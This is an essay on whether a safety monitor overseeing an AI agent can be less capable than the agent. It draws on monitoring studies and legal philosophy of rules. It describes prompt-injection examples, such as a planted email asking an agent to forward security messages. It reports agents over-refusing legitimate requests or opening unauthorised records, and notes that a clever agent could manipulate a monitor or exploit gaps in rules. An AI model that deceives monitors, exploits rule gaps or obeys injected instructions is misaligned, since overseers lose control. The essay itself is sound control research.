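# Can an action monitor be less intelligent than the system it judges?

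## What an action monitor decides

An action monitor is a component, separate from an AI agent, that allows, blocks or refers each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. The agent is an AI system, usually a large language model connected to tools, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and paying invoices. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent's actions take effect without that check unless someone adds one, such as an action monitor.

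Computer security has used components of this kind for half a century. *Position* (Siu, He et al., 2026) cites the reference monitor, J. P. Anderson's 1972 idea for a mechanism that checks every action against current permissions as it happens, instead of relying on an approval from the start of the session. A classical monitor can often decide by looking up permissions in a table, but a monitor for an AI agent frequently has to work out what somebody meant by a request in ordinary English, which is why people ask how intelligent it has to be.

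Many designers make the monitor weaker than the agent on purpose. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that probe computer systems for security holes, describes a setup in which a cheap model that the operator trusts checks every action of a strong model that the operator does not. A cheap monitor matters because it runs at every step. Operators also want to keep the same monitor when they replace the agent with each new frontier model. The difference in general ability between the monitor and the agent is called the capability gap, and the dispute is about how wide it can get before the monitor stops being useful.

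### From proposed action to verdict

Stripped down, a monitor is a function. In slightly simplified notation, Caldwell and colleagues write it as

J(P, φ(h, a)) → allow or block

Here *a* is the proposed action, *h* is the history so far (the user's request, plus each earlier action and its result), *P* is a policy that stays the same for every task, and φ selects which parts of the history the monitor receives. The operator's choice of φ is important, since a monitor can lack a fact simply because φ left it out.

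The agent proposes an action. The monitor receives the policy, the action and the selected history, and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the software around the agent executes the action and adds the result to the history. If it is "block", the software doesn't execute the action, and the agent gets a notice and can try something else.

Many systems add escalation, which passes a doubtful case to a stronger model or a person. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* proposes a monitor that can allow, deny or escalate. The monitor first applies fixed checks, such as a requirement that a company keep at least six months of cash. A second model then compares whatever passed those checks with written guidance about the purpose of the mandate. It can change an "allow" to an escalation or a denial, but it can never loosen a verdict.

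An action monitor decides whether an action is admissible, meaning that the rules in force, together with whatever the person in charge has authorised, permit it in the circumstances. Haryanto distinguishes admissibility from alignment, the training that gives a model good tendencies. A well-meaning agent can still exceed its authority, just as an honest employee can sign a contract without the authority to sign it.

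A monitor rarely has all the facts, though. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a test of agents doing office work, separates whether an action is authorised from what the available evidence warrants. Given all the facts, an action is either authorised or not, but the available evidence may warrant "allow", "deny" or "unknown". A monitor can therefore reason correctly from the evidence it has and still get the answer wrong. "Unknown" is the natural place to escalate.

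### The same action, allowed and forbidden

Git is a program that programmers use to keep track of versions of their code, and a "push" sends code from their machine to a server. A push to the team's private repository is routine, but the same push to a public repository leaks the team's code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives this example to explain a change to the monitor on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push goes through.

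The same command can be permitted in one situation and forbidden in another, which is called context-dependent admissibility. In `git push origin main`, "origin" is a nickname that a settings file turns into an address, and a setting on another machine determines whether that address is public. The command alone therefore doesn't show whether the push would go to a public address. Anthropic describes a second case, `git reset --hard`, which can discard work that the programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. If there is no such work, there is little to lose, so the monitor now receives the repository's current status before it judges the command.

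Outside Git, Siu and colleagues examined all 45 attack tasks in two standard tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. For every task, they could construct a plausible situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action. For example, sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address looks like theft, but people also do it when a visa agency needs the documents. One author made up the scenarios, so the exercise shows that innocent versions exist, but not how common they are. A monitor that sees only the text and picks the likelier explanation might still do reasonably well in some settings.

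Zhao and Lin designed their tasks so that a monitor cannot tell from the request alone which decision is right. The tasks come in pairs with identical requests, and only the company's records differ, such as whether a new payee has passed verification. A simple text classifier got half of the individual cases right, which is no better than chance, and did not get both cases right in any pair.

### Four questions about every action

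If the text of an action does not settle its admissibility, something else has to. Siu and colleagues argue that four questions need an answer at every step:

- Who issued the command, and does that source have the authority to issue it?
- Is the overall task sanctioned?
- Does this particular action serve the task?
- Do data stay within their bounds?

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a sentence, supposedly from an administrator, ordering the agent to delete its stored summaries. The user has the authority to order that deletion, but the page doesn't. A support agent investigating one person's login problem that rewrites password rules for the whole organisation has taken on a task nobody authorised. An agent told to free up storage that wipes the production database is still pursuing its task, but is doing far more than the task requires. A legal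 research agent that learns a sealed witness's identity while helping one attorney on Monday, then mentions it to an attorney on another case on Friday, has carried data across a boundary, although the disclosure looks like ordinary help from within Friday's session.

An action can serve its task perfectly and still be inadmissible because nobody authorized the task. A monitor that checks only whether each step fits the current plan will therefore approve a well-executed plan for an unauthorized task.

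*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the context formally. It has six parts: the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's stored memory, the state of outside systems, the set of sources whose identity the system has verified, and a map of who may access what. The paper treats security as a relation between an action and a context. Some parts of the context demand much more of a monitor than others. A short program can read an access map, but no table records whether wiping a directory "serves" a request to free up space. For judgments like that, the framework relies on oracles, which are idealised functions that specify what a monitor would need to find out, and it does not promise that anyone can build them perfectly.

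### Two ways to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of inadmissible actions that the monitor allows. The false block rate is the share of admissible actions that it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor can get a miss rate of zero by blocking every action, or a false block rate of zero by allowing every action.

Less extreme versions of this occur in experiments. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, trained the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a monitor on different sets of information. With the history of the agent's interactions with a tool and the details of the final action, it missed 4.6% of harmful actions and blocked 18.8% of harmless ones. With only the details of the final action, it missed 4.5% and blocked 89.0%. The second monitor looks slightly better on miss rate alone, but it blocks too many harmless actions to be useful.

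Yan and colleagues therefore combine both rates into one score, 100 − 2*m* − 1.5*f*, where *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false block rate, both in per cent, and negative results count as zero. A monitor that blocks everything or allows everything scores zero. The weights are an assumption about how harmful each kind of error is, and a bank and a hobby programmer would presumably choose different ones.

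A single score can also hide which kinds of errors a system makes. In Zhao and Lin's test, which measures agents' own judgment, not a separate monitor's, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon handled 59.8% and 59.3% of the paired tasks correctly, a statistical tie. Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests. Neon refused or deferred only 7.3%, but it opened protected records in 34.3% of the unauthorised cases.

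Violations are also rare. Caldwell and colleagues had five professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, label 4,897 agent actions. By majority vote, 7.7% of the actions broke the limits in the user's request, so a monitor that allowed everything would have been right 92.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, given the policy, the request and the proposed action, missed 5.8% of the violations and blocked about 12.5% of the admissible actions. Because admissible actions outnumbered violations twelve to one, roughly six in ten of the actions it blocked were admissible. The testers were unanimous on only 88.1% of the actions, so part of the measured error is disagreement about where the limits lay.

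### Four senses of "less intelligent"

A monitor may have lower general ability than the agent, know less about the situation, spend less computation on each decision, or be less skilled at telling admissible actions from inadmissible ones. It can be behind the agent in one of these and ahead in another, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the others.

What a monitor knows can matter more than how capable it is. In Caldwell and colleagues' data, Opus 4.8 caught 94.2% of the violations when it had the user's request, but only 1.6% when it had just the standing policy and the proposed action. This drop is unsurprising because the test states the limits only in the request. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, caught 80.1% with the request, which was 14 points below Opus with the same information but far above Opus without the request. Giving Opus the whole transcript reduced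 its catch rate to 84.1%, though a larger share of its blocks were correct.

Zhao and Lin's results also suggest that missing facts are the bigger problem. In unauthorised cases, only 9.3% of the violations they recorded came from a model that had gathered enough evidence and still decided wrongly. In most of the rest, the model opened protected records too early. That split depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and 42 of the 100 tasks restricted what the agent could read.

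Some designers deliberately withhold information from the monitor. The monitor in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps and the full proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning. Caldwell and colleagues remove the reasoning in all but one of their set-ups, because an untrustworthy agent could use it to manipulate the monitor. A monitor can also have more information than its agent. For example, Claude Code's monitor receives information on whether a repository is public, even if the agent hasn't checked.

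A monitor's intelligence is also distinct from the computation it uses, since a less able model can use more computation than an abler one by deliberating longer. Anthropic says its monitor adds a small number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to each action. Price roughly indicates computation, and the most expensive monitor in Caldwell and colleagues' comparison was not the best. With full transcripts, GLM-5.2 matched the testers' labels more closely than Opus 4.8 did, and it cost $6.01 per thousand decisions, compared with $17.64 for Opus 4.8.

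Yan and colleagues provide the clearest case of skill mattering more than general ability. Their test uses tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out but turn harmful on one particular final action.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, a small model trained for the task | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Simple classifier using word counts | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4, without special training | 22.2% | 80.4% |

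The first two monitors were trained on examples from the same benchmark, which makes their results look better. On unfamiliar tools, Yan and colleagues' system had a false block rate of 25.5%. The result in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) was less dramatic. Its monitor, trained on safe and unsafe actions in the same context, performed about as well as GPT-5.4.

Skill at oversight still depends partly on general intelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models this skill as rising with general intelligence between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a system is too weak to do the job at all, and on the upper one, more intelligence brings no further improvement. The rates of missed threats and false alarms may not level off together. In *AgentTrust*'s tests (2026), the share of threats caught levelled off even with a small model, while more capable models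 raised fewer false alarms.

### The competing answers

The question of whether a monitor can be less intelligent than the agent it judges has five main answers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the non-profit LawZero to build such monitors, has supported three of them.

- Yes, because people can settle the rules before any case arises, and applying a settled rule takes little intelligence.
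- No, because applying even a clear rule to a new case takes judgment, and often the same judgment that the agent needed to act.
- No, because an agent that understands more than its monitor can find actions the monitor will misjudge; in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025), Bengio wants the monitor to be "at least as smart" as the agent.
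- Yes, because checking an action is easier than coming up with it; Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a monitor needs less computation because it specialises in predicting harm.
- Yes, at a price, because a simple monitor can refuse whenever it is unsure, as Bengio also proposes, so long as not acting is a safe default.

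## The case for rules settled in advance

People who think a simple monitor can oversee a clever agent often have in mind a division of labour in which somebody does the hard thinking once, when writing the rules, and the monitor only has to look things up. Filing deadlines for elections work this way. Whoever chose the deadline had to think about how long candidates need to collect signatures and how long it takes to print ballots, but a clerk can enforce it by reading a clock.

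Lawyers call this style of decision-making formalism, usually as an insult. Schauer (1988) defends a careful version of it in *Formalism*. He accepts that many legal words have no settled meaning in borderline cases, and that judges should sometimes depart from the letter of the law. But he argues that rules work by screening off facts that a sensitive decision-maker would otherwise consider, and that this is sometimes worthwhile. This makes rules attractive for a monitor, because it doesn't need to be able to weigh facts that it never has to consider.

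### What it means to follow a rule

In one of Schauer's examples, a real dispute from Vermont, a state senator named Hunter brought in his petition to stand for re-election at 5:03 p.m. on 21 July 1986, three minutes after the statutory deadline. The county clerk, Jane Norman, refused it. Hunter sued, saying that the clerk's office had wrongly told him to come in person and that he would otherwise have filed earlier that day. He won, apparently because of an earlier Vermont ruling that deadlines must yield when an official's mistake causes someone to miss them.

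Norman needed only a clock, while the court needed testimony about a telephone call, a precedent and a view about fairness. But even a sympathetic judge had to accept that 5:03 came after 5:00. A monitor could make that comparison and escalate the rest of the decision.

A rule in this sense is stricter than a rule of thumb. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to keep the park quiet, and some citizens want to put an old truck there as a war memorial. The truck makes no noise, so keeping it out would not serve the ban's purpose. Someone who treats the ban as a rule of thumb would let the truck in, but someone who treats it as a rule would keep it out because it is a vehicle. Schauer argues that if the ban gave way whenever it conflicted with its purpose, every decision would be the same as if the town had adopted only the purpose. In his later book *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he describes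 rules as generalisations that people stick to even when the generalisation fails.

A monitor could work from a rule's purpose instead of the rule, but purposes have further purposes behind them. The town wants a quiet park because it wants its residents to enjoy themselves. A motorcade through the park for a local Olympic champion and a popular president who cannot walk would spoil the quiet but delight the residents. A monitor that serves purposes has to decide how far up this chain to go, and each step takes more understanding of the town.

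The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), gave a more general account of how rules affect reasoning. An ordinary reason counts for or against an action, whereas an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A soldier who receives an order has a reason to obey it and also a reason not to act on his own opinion of its merits. Raz did not think exclusionary reasons exclude every other reason. A soldier should still refuse to commit an atrocity, so someone has to know which reasons an order does not exclude.

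In his 1991 book, Schauer also came to accept that exceptionally strong reasons may override a rule. That may be sensible for judges, but it is less useful for building a simple monitor, because recognising an exceptional case takes the kind of judgment the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why anyone would accept the bad results

Rules followed strictly will sometimes give the wrong answer, as their defenders admit. Schauer writes that rules "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity". A decision-maker bound by a rule can at most match the best decision and will sometimes do worse.

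In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, replies that people overrate perfect decisions. Children will accept a ban on afternoon television, he says, but not a ban that applies to only one of them. A court that decides one case by weighing nine factors will struggle to convince the loser of the next that a tenth factor justified a different result. Announcing a general rule also constrains the judge, who can't drop it when he dislikes where it leads. And a clear rule makes it easier for him to be brave, because freeing a hated criminal is easier when earlier cases plainly require it than when the procedure was unfair "on balance".

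Most of these arguments about human judges also apply to monitors. For a monitor, equal treatment means giving the same verdict on the same action in the same circumstances, which also makes the monitor much easier to test. The counterpart of a judge's courage is resistance to persuasion. A cleverly worded web page might persuade a language model to make an exception, but it can't change the result of a program that checks whether 5:03 is later than 5:00.

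Schauer emphasizes who has the authority to decide what. A park keeper who may admit harmless vehicles has to decide what the ban is for and whether a particular vehicle defeats that purpose, instead of only whether something is a vehicle. Reasonable keepers will disagree about this, and some will get it wrong. A town might also prefer that its council, and not its park keeper, decide what the park is for. It might prefer this even if the keeper is wiser than the council, so there is a reason to restrict a monitor's discretion that doesn't depend on how capable the monitor is.

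A footnote in the same article describes how old universities once told students just to be honourable. This worked while students agreed on what honour required. As the student body became more varied, that agreement broke down, and universities adopted specific rules, such as a ban on buying term papers. Students could follow these rules without sharing a view of honour, and a monitor could likewise apply specific rules without understanding the principle behind them.

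### When a rule is worth writing

Whether to settle things in advance depends partly on cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court sets afterwards. For example, Kaplow (1997) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a rule might list the substances nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard might forbid releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to work out which ones qualify.

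Writing the list takes more work than writing the standard, because somebody has to study the substances and pick safe thresholds. The standard puts that work off until a factory wants to know what it may discharge. Under the rule, the factory and later the court just consult the list, but under the standard each may need an inquiry of its own. More factories will also comply with the list, since they can easily find out what is on it. Lawmakers write the rule once, and it saves work each time someone uses it, so the rule is better if the situation comes up often enough. Kaplow would write rules for the fluids that dry cleaners and garages throw away every day, but might leave a rarely used chemical to a standard, since the case may never arise.

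In symbols, let *W* be the cost of writing a norm and *u* the cost of each use. The rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds

(*W*(rule) − *W*(standard)) ÷ (*u*(standard) − *u*(rule))

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company's agents send files to outside addresses. A rule listing who may receive which type of file costs $4,100 in staff time to write and $0.001 per action to apply, because a short program can check it. The standard "send files only to people who need them" costs $100 to write but $0.021 per action to apply, because it requires a strong language model. The rule costs $4,000 more to write and saves $0.02 per action, so it breaks even at 200,000 actions.

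| Actions checked | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $4,110 | $310 |
| 200,000 | $4,300 | $4,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,100 | $21,100 |

A monitor checks every action, so the number of checks grows quickly. Kaplow points out that the relevant frequency is how often an activity occurs, not how often people dispute it, so the many harmless actions a monitor approves all count toward the total.

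The example leaves out mistakes, which can reverse the result. If the rule misjudges one more action in every hundred than the standard does, and each mistake costs $1, the rule costs an extra cent per action. That halves its advantage and raises the break-even point to 400,000 actions. If each mistake costs $3, the rule is more expensive than the standard per action, and the loss grows with volume. High volume favours rules only where the rule is nearly as accurate as the judgment it replaces, or where its mistakes are cheap.

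Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, though he notes that lawmakers can revise rules and that tax codes change often without becoming useless. If the company's agents get new tools every month and the list needs rewriting each time, whether the list is worth writing depends on how many actions the monitor checks between rewrites.

### A detailed rule is still a rule

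Kaplow argues that rules need not be cruder than standards, because how much detail a norm contains is a separate choice from when someone supplies that detail. Tax codes are fixed beforehand and are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to decide a fair tax payment. A standard could in principle take everything into account, but nobody spends unlimited effort applying one. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, the parties don't commission extensive expert studies.

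A policy with ten thousand entries takes no more understanding to apply than a policy with ten, which helps the case for simple monitors a good deal. Schauer warns, however, that detail brings its own errors. He imagines a park that admits vehicles according to a formula involving their horizontal and vertical perimeters and the average size of the largest American cars from the year before. The formula leaves nothing to opinion, but a park keeper would often miscalculate it, whereas a computer with the measurements would not. So one of the traditional objections to very detailed rules mostly disappears when software applies them, though the rules are still difficult to write.

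### A policy for each task

Language models have made rules much easier to write. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for every task and ordinary code enforces it.

The policy writer receives the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies, and what Tsai and Bagdasarian call trusted context, meaning information the developer believes an attacker can't tamper with. In their prototype, this included usernames, email addresses, the date, and the names of files and folders. It excluded the text of emails, because anyone can send one, so a malicious email that the agent may read later never reaches the policy writer.

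For each command, the policy records whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and a reason in plain English that a person can check. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user named Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The resulting policy lets the agent send an email only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has an address at her workplace, and the subject line contains "urgent". It forbids deleting emails, since the task doesn't call for that.

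A short program enforces the policy without using a language model. It compares each proposed command with the policy and either passes it on or refuses it. After a refusal, the agent receives the written reason and can try something else. The agent gives up after repeated failures, ten at most.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a simple agent on 20 invented office tasks, such as backing up important files. Averaged over five runs, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade every change to files or emails. Some tasks failed with Conseca because it blocked harmless steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent couldn't find another way to finish.

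To test security, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. The agent without a policy forwarded messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Which actions were allowed therefore depended on context, even though the program checking them had no understanding of context. However, one planted email is weak evidence of security in general, and they describe their results as preliminary.

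By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule used for one task and then discarded should not be worth the effort of writing. It can be worthwhile here because a model can write one in a few seconds, which no legislature has ever been able to do. Frequent use therefore matters less in deciding whether to write a rule.

### How much generated policies vary

Scalia's argument from equal treatment assumes that the rule stays the same from one case to the next, which may not be true if a model writes a new policy each time. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models repeatedly write policies for the same functions in banking, messaging, travel and office applications. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero, but the average similarity between the policies was still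 only about 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. The policies' structure was fairly stable, at 0.91, but their meaning was less so, at 0.60.

Two written policies can differ and still give the same verdict on nearly every action an agent proposes, so the difference between them isn't an error rate. But two employees who make the same request could end up under different rules, and a mistake that someone corrects in one policy may come back in the next.

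Gong and colleagues therefore have the policies written earlier, while developers are building the application. In their system, CSAgent, a model predicts why a user might want each of the application's functions. The policy for deleting a file then depends on the reason. To clean up temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. To remove a specific file, the user must have named it and the system must not depend on it. To clear out duplicates, the files must be verified duplicates and a recent backup must exist. The Android applications they tested had about 150 such policies each, which illustrates how rules can be detailed and still fixed beforehand.

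A model still has to judge at run time which reason fits the user's request. Choosing from a short list is easier than writing a policy. If no reason fits, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to plan again.

On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.18% without protection to 1.97% with CSAgent. A comparison system that wrote its policies at run time let through 4.82%. But CSAgent also reduced the share of original tasks the agent completed under attack, from 53.75% to 35.48%. Part of that loss comes from the test, which ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real system could have asked the user.

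In two other tests, a few attacks got through because the first set of policies had gaps. CSAgent blocked them all after one round of revision, although attacks that have already exposed a gap are easier to stop than new ones. Kaplow describes legal precedent similarly, as a standard that turns into a rule one case at a time. He is not very impressed by this process. He suggests that lawmakers may learn more from a study at the outset than from waiting for cases, and people have no guidance until a precedent is set.

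### Norms on the network, and a separate moral module

Two proposals from 2026 go further in separating the writing of rules from their enforcement. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing norms about information at the points where data leave an agent. It builds on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it may be proper to send medical details to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service. Tran and colleagues would compile such norms into a function that takes the sender, the recipient, the task and labels on the data, and runs whenever one component sends another a message.

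Such a check is simple only if someone has already labelled the data correctly. Recognising that a calendar entry ("Thursday, 3 p.m., oncology") contains medical information takes some understanding, which the check lacks. In the proposed design, a router sends only clear-cut requests to the fixed checks. It passes the rest to a "semantic engine", which judges the user's intent and the current task and can refer a case to a person. Tran and colleagues say that fixed enforcement works well when people know beforehand which agents will be involved, but that agents which start sub-agents or pick up new tools need something more. They present a design but no measurements.

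In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) separate moral reasoning from both the agent and the action monitor. In GRACE, a Moral Module uses formal logic to work out which types of action are permissible. The agent receives this list and chooses an action. The action monitor, called the Guard, then checks that the action belongs to a permitted type. A Moral Advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the Moral Module's rules when they lead to bad behaviour.

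One example is an AI therapist with two rules, one to protect private data and a higher-priority one to follow the patient's express wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the first rule applies and the system does nothing. The adviser then adds a third rule, to report a foreseeable risk of harm, which outranks privacy. Next time the patient adds, "please do not intervene". The duty to report now conflicts with the duty to respect his wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The Moral Module lists both options as permissible, and the agent chooses between them.

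That last step is awkward for anyone who hopes to control the agent with rules, because when the rules don't settle a case, this design leaves the decision to the agent they were meant to constrain. The adviser can rank the two duties afterwards, but that may be too late for this patient. Even the Guard's job isn't always mechanical. If the agent proposes to report the risk by calling a number, the Guard has to establish whether it is an emergency number, and Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings such checks will be "probabilistic at best". Their paper uses this example to illustrate the architecture and leaves measurement to later work.

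### Where the intelligence goes

None of these systems uses less intelligence overall. In the Conseca experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the policies, and the agent ran on the same model. Gong and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 to write theirs because a stronger reasoning model writes better policies than they could practically generate at run time. So the policy writer was apparently never weaker than the agent. The results support using a simple enforcer when a capable model writes the policies, but they don't show how well a weak policy writer would do.

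Moving the intelligence from the monitor to the policy writer still has benefits. The policy writer does its work before the agent has read anything hostile, and a person can inspect the policy before the agent acts. A slow and expensive model is practical if it runs once per task or application instead of once per action. These designs suggest that the component that allows or blocks actions can be much less able than the agent when someone has managed to write down which actions are allowed.

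Rules written in advance can spare a monitor some reasoning, but it is harder for them to supply the knowledge it needs. A rule against pushing code to public repositories is easy to apply only if the monitor knows which repositories are public. Tsai and Bagdasarian face a harder version of this problem when a user tells the agent to do whatever the manager's email asks. The right policy then depends on the email, which the policy writer isn't allowed to read. Letting it read the email would produce a better policy but would also give an attacker a way to influence that policy.

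### Cases the writer did not foresee

Every rule fits its purpose imperfectly. A speed limit of 55 is over-inclusive because it forbids driving safely at 60 on an empty road in perfect weather. It is also under-inclusive because it permits driving at 50 in thick fog. When a monitor applies a prohibition, over-inclusion produces false blocks and under-inclusion produces misses. The effects are reversed for a rule that grants permission, because a permission that is too broad lets harmful actions through.

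The policy for Alice's emails has both faults. If a colleague writes with the subject "Server down, please help", the agent can't reply under that subject, because it doesn't contain the word "urgent". But the agent can send any colleague anything, including things they shouldn't see, if it puts "urgent" in the subject line. The test for a work address must also fix where the address ends, or it will accept a stranger's domain that merely begins with the company's name. A thoughtful person looking at an actual email would make none of these mistakes, but the writer of the policy had to commit to a pattern before seeing any email.

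There are also actions that no rule covers. Schauer distinguishes a closed system, whose own rules are enough to answer its questions, from a complete one, which has an answer for every question that comes up. Arithmetic is closed but not complete in this sense, because its rules determine the sum of 97 and 53 but not what to do about poverty. Designers can make a monitor's policy complete by adding a default, as Conseca does by refusing everything the policy doesn't permit. But a default gives all unforeseen actions the same verdict, however different they are. Allowing them all lets through every new kind of harm, while blocking them all stops every new kind of useful work. CSAgent avoids both problems by asking the user when no rule applies, though this takes up the user's time.

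Actions that a rule's writer foresaw individually can also cause unforeseen harm in combination. Conseca checks each action separately, and Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that emails that are harmless individually can flood an inbox. A rule could cap the number of emails, but someone would have to think of it first, and permitted steps can be combined in a great many ways.

An agent that knows more ways of reaching a goal will propose more actions that the writer of the rules never imagined, even if it means well. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume that the agent means well and is at worst mistaken or misled, so their experiments don't cover an agent that looks for gaps in the rules. Writing about law, Kaplow observes that taxpayers devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules, and that spelling out the law in advance may make evasion easier because people can see exactly where it stops.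 An agent under Conseca learns something similar from every refusal, because each one includes the reason.

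## The case that applying a rule takes judgment

If applying a written rule took almost no intelligence, a simple monitor could check a far cleverer agent. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant calls the ability to apply rules judgment, and treats it as separate from knowing them. He observes that a doctor, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of the job well enough to teach them and still misapply them to a particular case.

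### Why more rules don't solve the problem

Kant points out that written instructions on when each rule applies would also be rules, so the bad doctor would need judgment to apply them too. He concludes that people can practise judgment but can't learn it from more rules. He thinks examples sharpen it, although he warns that they seldom fit a rule exactly and that people who rely on them start using rules as mere formulas.

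Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a similar problem about examples. In section 185, a pupil has learned to write out the even numbers and passed tests up to 1,000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on". Everything he wrote before 1,000 fits both his version and the teacher's. Section 201 turns this into a paradox. If every action fits a rule under some interpretation, the rule doesn't seem to determine what to do.

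Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer is 5, because she has always meant "quus" by "plus". Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise.

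Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks what fact about her proves it wrong. All her past sums fit both functions. If she cites a general rule for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. She might appeal to how she is disposed to answer, but she has dispositions only for numbers small enough for her to handle, and the sceptic can redefine "quus" to differ from "plus" only for larger numbers.

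Kripke doesn't accept that nobody means anything. He suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we say someone means addition when her answers agree with those of the people around her. The philosopher John McDowell thinks the paradox comes from falsely assuming that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. On his reading, training eventually enables a pupil to simply continue the series as other people do.

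The argument that no rule applies itself goes like this:

1. A rule describes a type of case, so whoever applies it has to determine whether the case at hand is of that type.
2. A further rule could guide that decision, but it also describes a type of case, so the same problem comes up again.
3. Examples don't end the series, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.
4. Nobody can consult an endless series of rules before acting.
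5. So anyone who applies a rule must at some point apply it without consulting anything further.

This proves that following a rule takes some competence that isn't in the rule's text, but not that the competence has to be impressive. When a program checks whether 5:03 is later than 5:00, the processor's circuits compare the two numbers without needing a further rule for how to do it. The regress also applies to the agent, so if it showed that monitors couldn't follow rules, it would show that agents couldn't either.

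A rule takes more competence to apply when its words are further from what the monitor can detect directly. A rule to block a push when a repository's visibility setting reads "public" takes little, while a rule to block a push that would harm the company takes a lot. Whoever writes the policy can word a rule closer to what the monitor can detect, but only by doing some of the interpreting beforehand.

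Wittgenstein's pupil also illustrates a limit of testing. A monitor that gives the right verdict on a thousand test cases may have learned a different rule that happens to agree with the intended one on those cases. Yan and colleagues' trained monitor, for example, blocked about a quarter of harmless actions when the tools were unfamiliar. More general intelligence wouldn't necessarily help. The pupil follows a more complicated rule than the teacher's and makes no mistakes in it, but he lacks the teacher's sense of what counts as going on in the same way. A small model trained on many human verdicts might have more of that sense than a much more capable agent.

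### Hart's vehicles

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller had a related argument in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958, about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) says the rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is unclear. He was replying to the American legal realists, who stressed how much freedom judges have in practice. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from a 1931 Supreme Court case about whether an aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states.

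Hart argues that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Logic can't settle these cases, because it only shows what follows once someone has decided whether roller skates are vehicles. As Hart puts it, "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded". Somebody has to take responsibility for the decision, and Hart thinks judges who do so exercise discretion, much as a legislator would.

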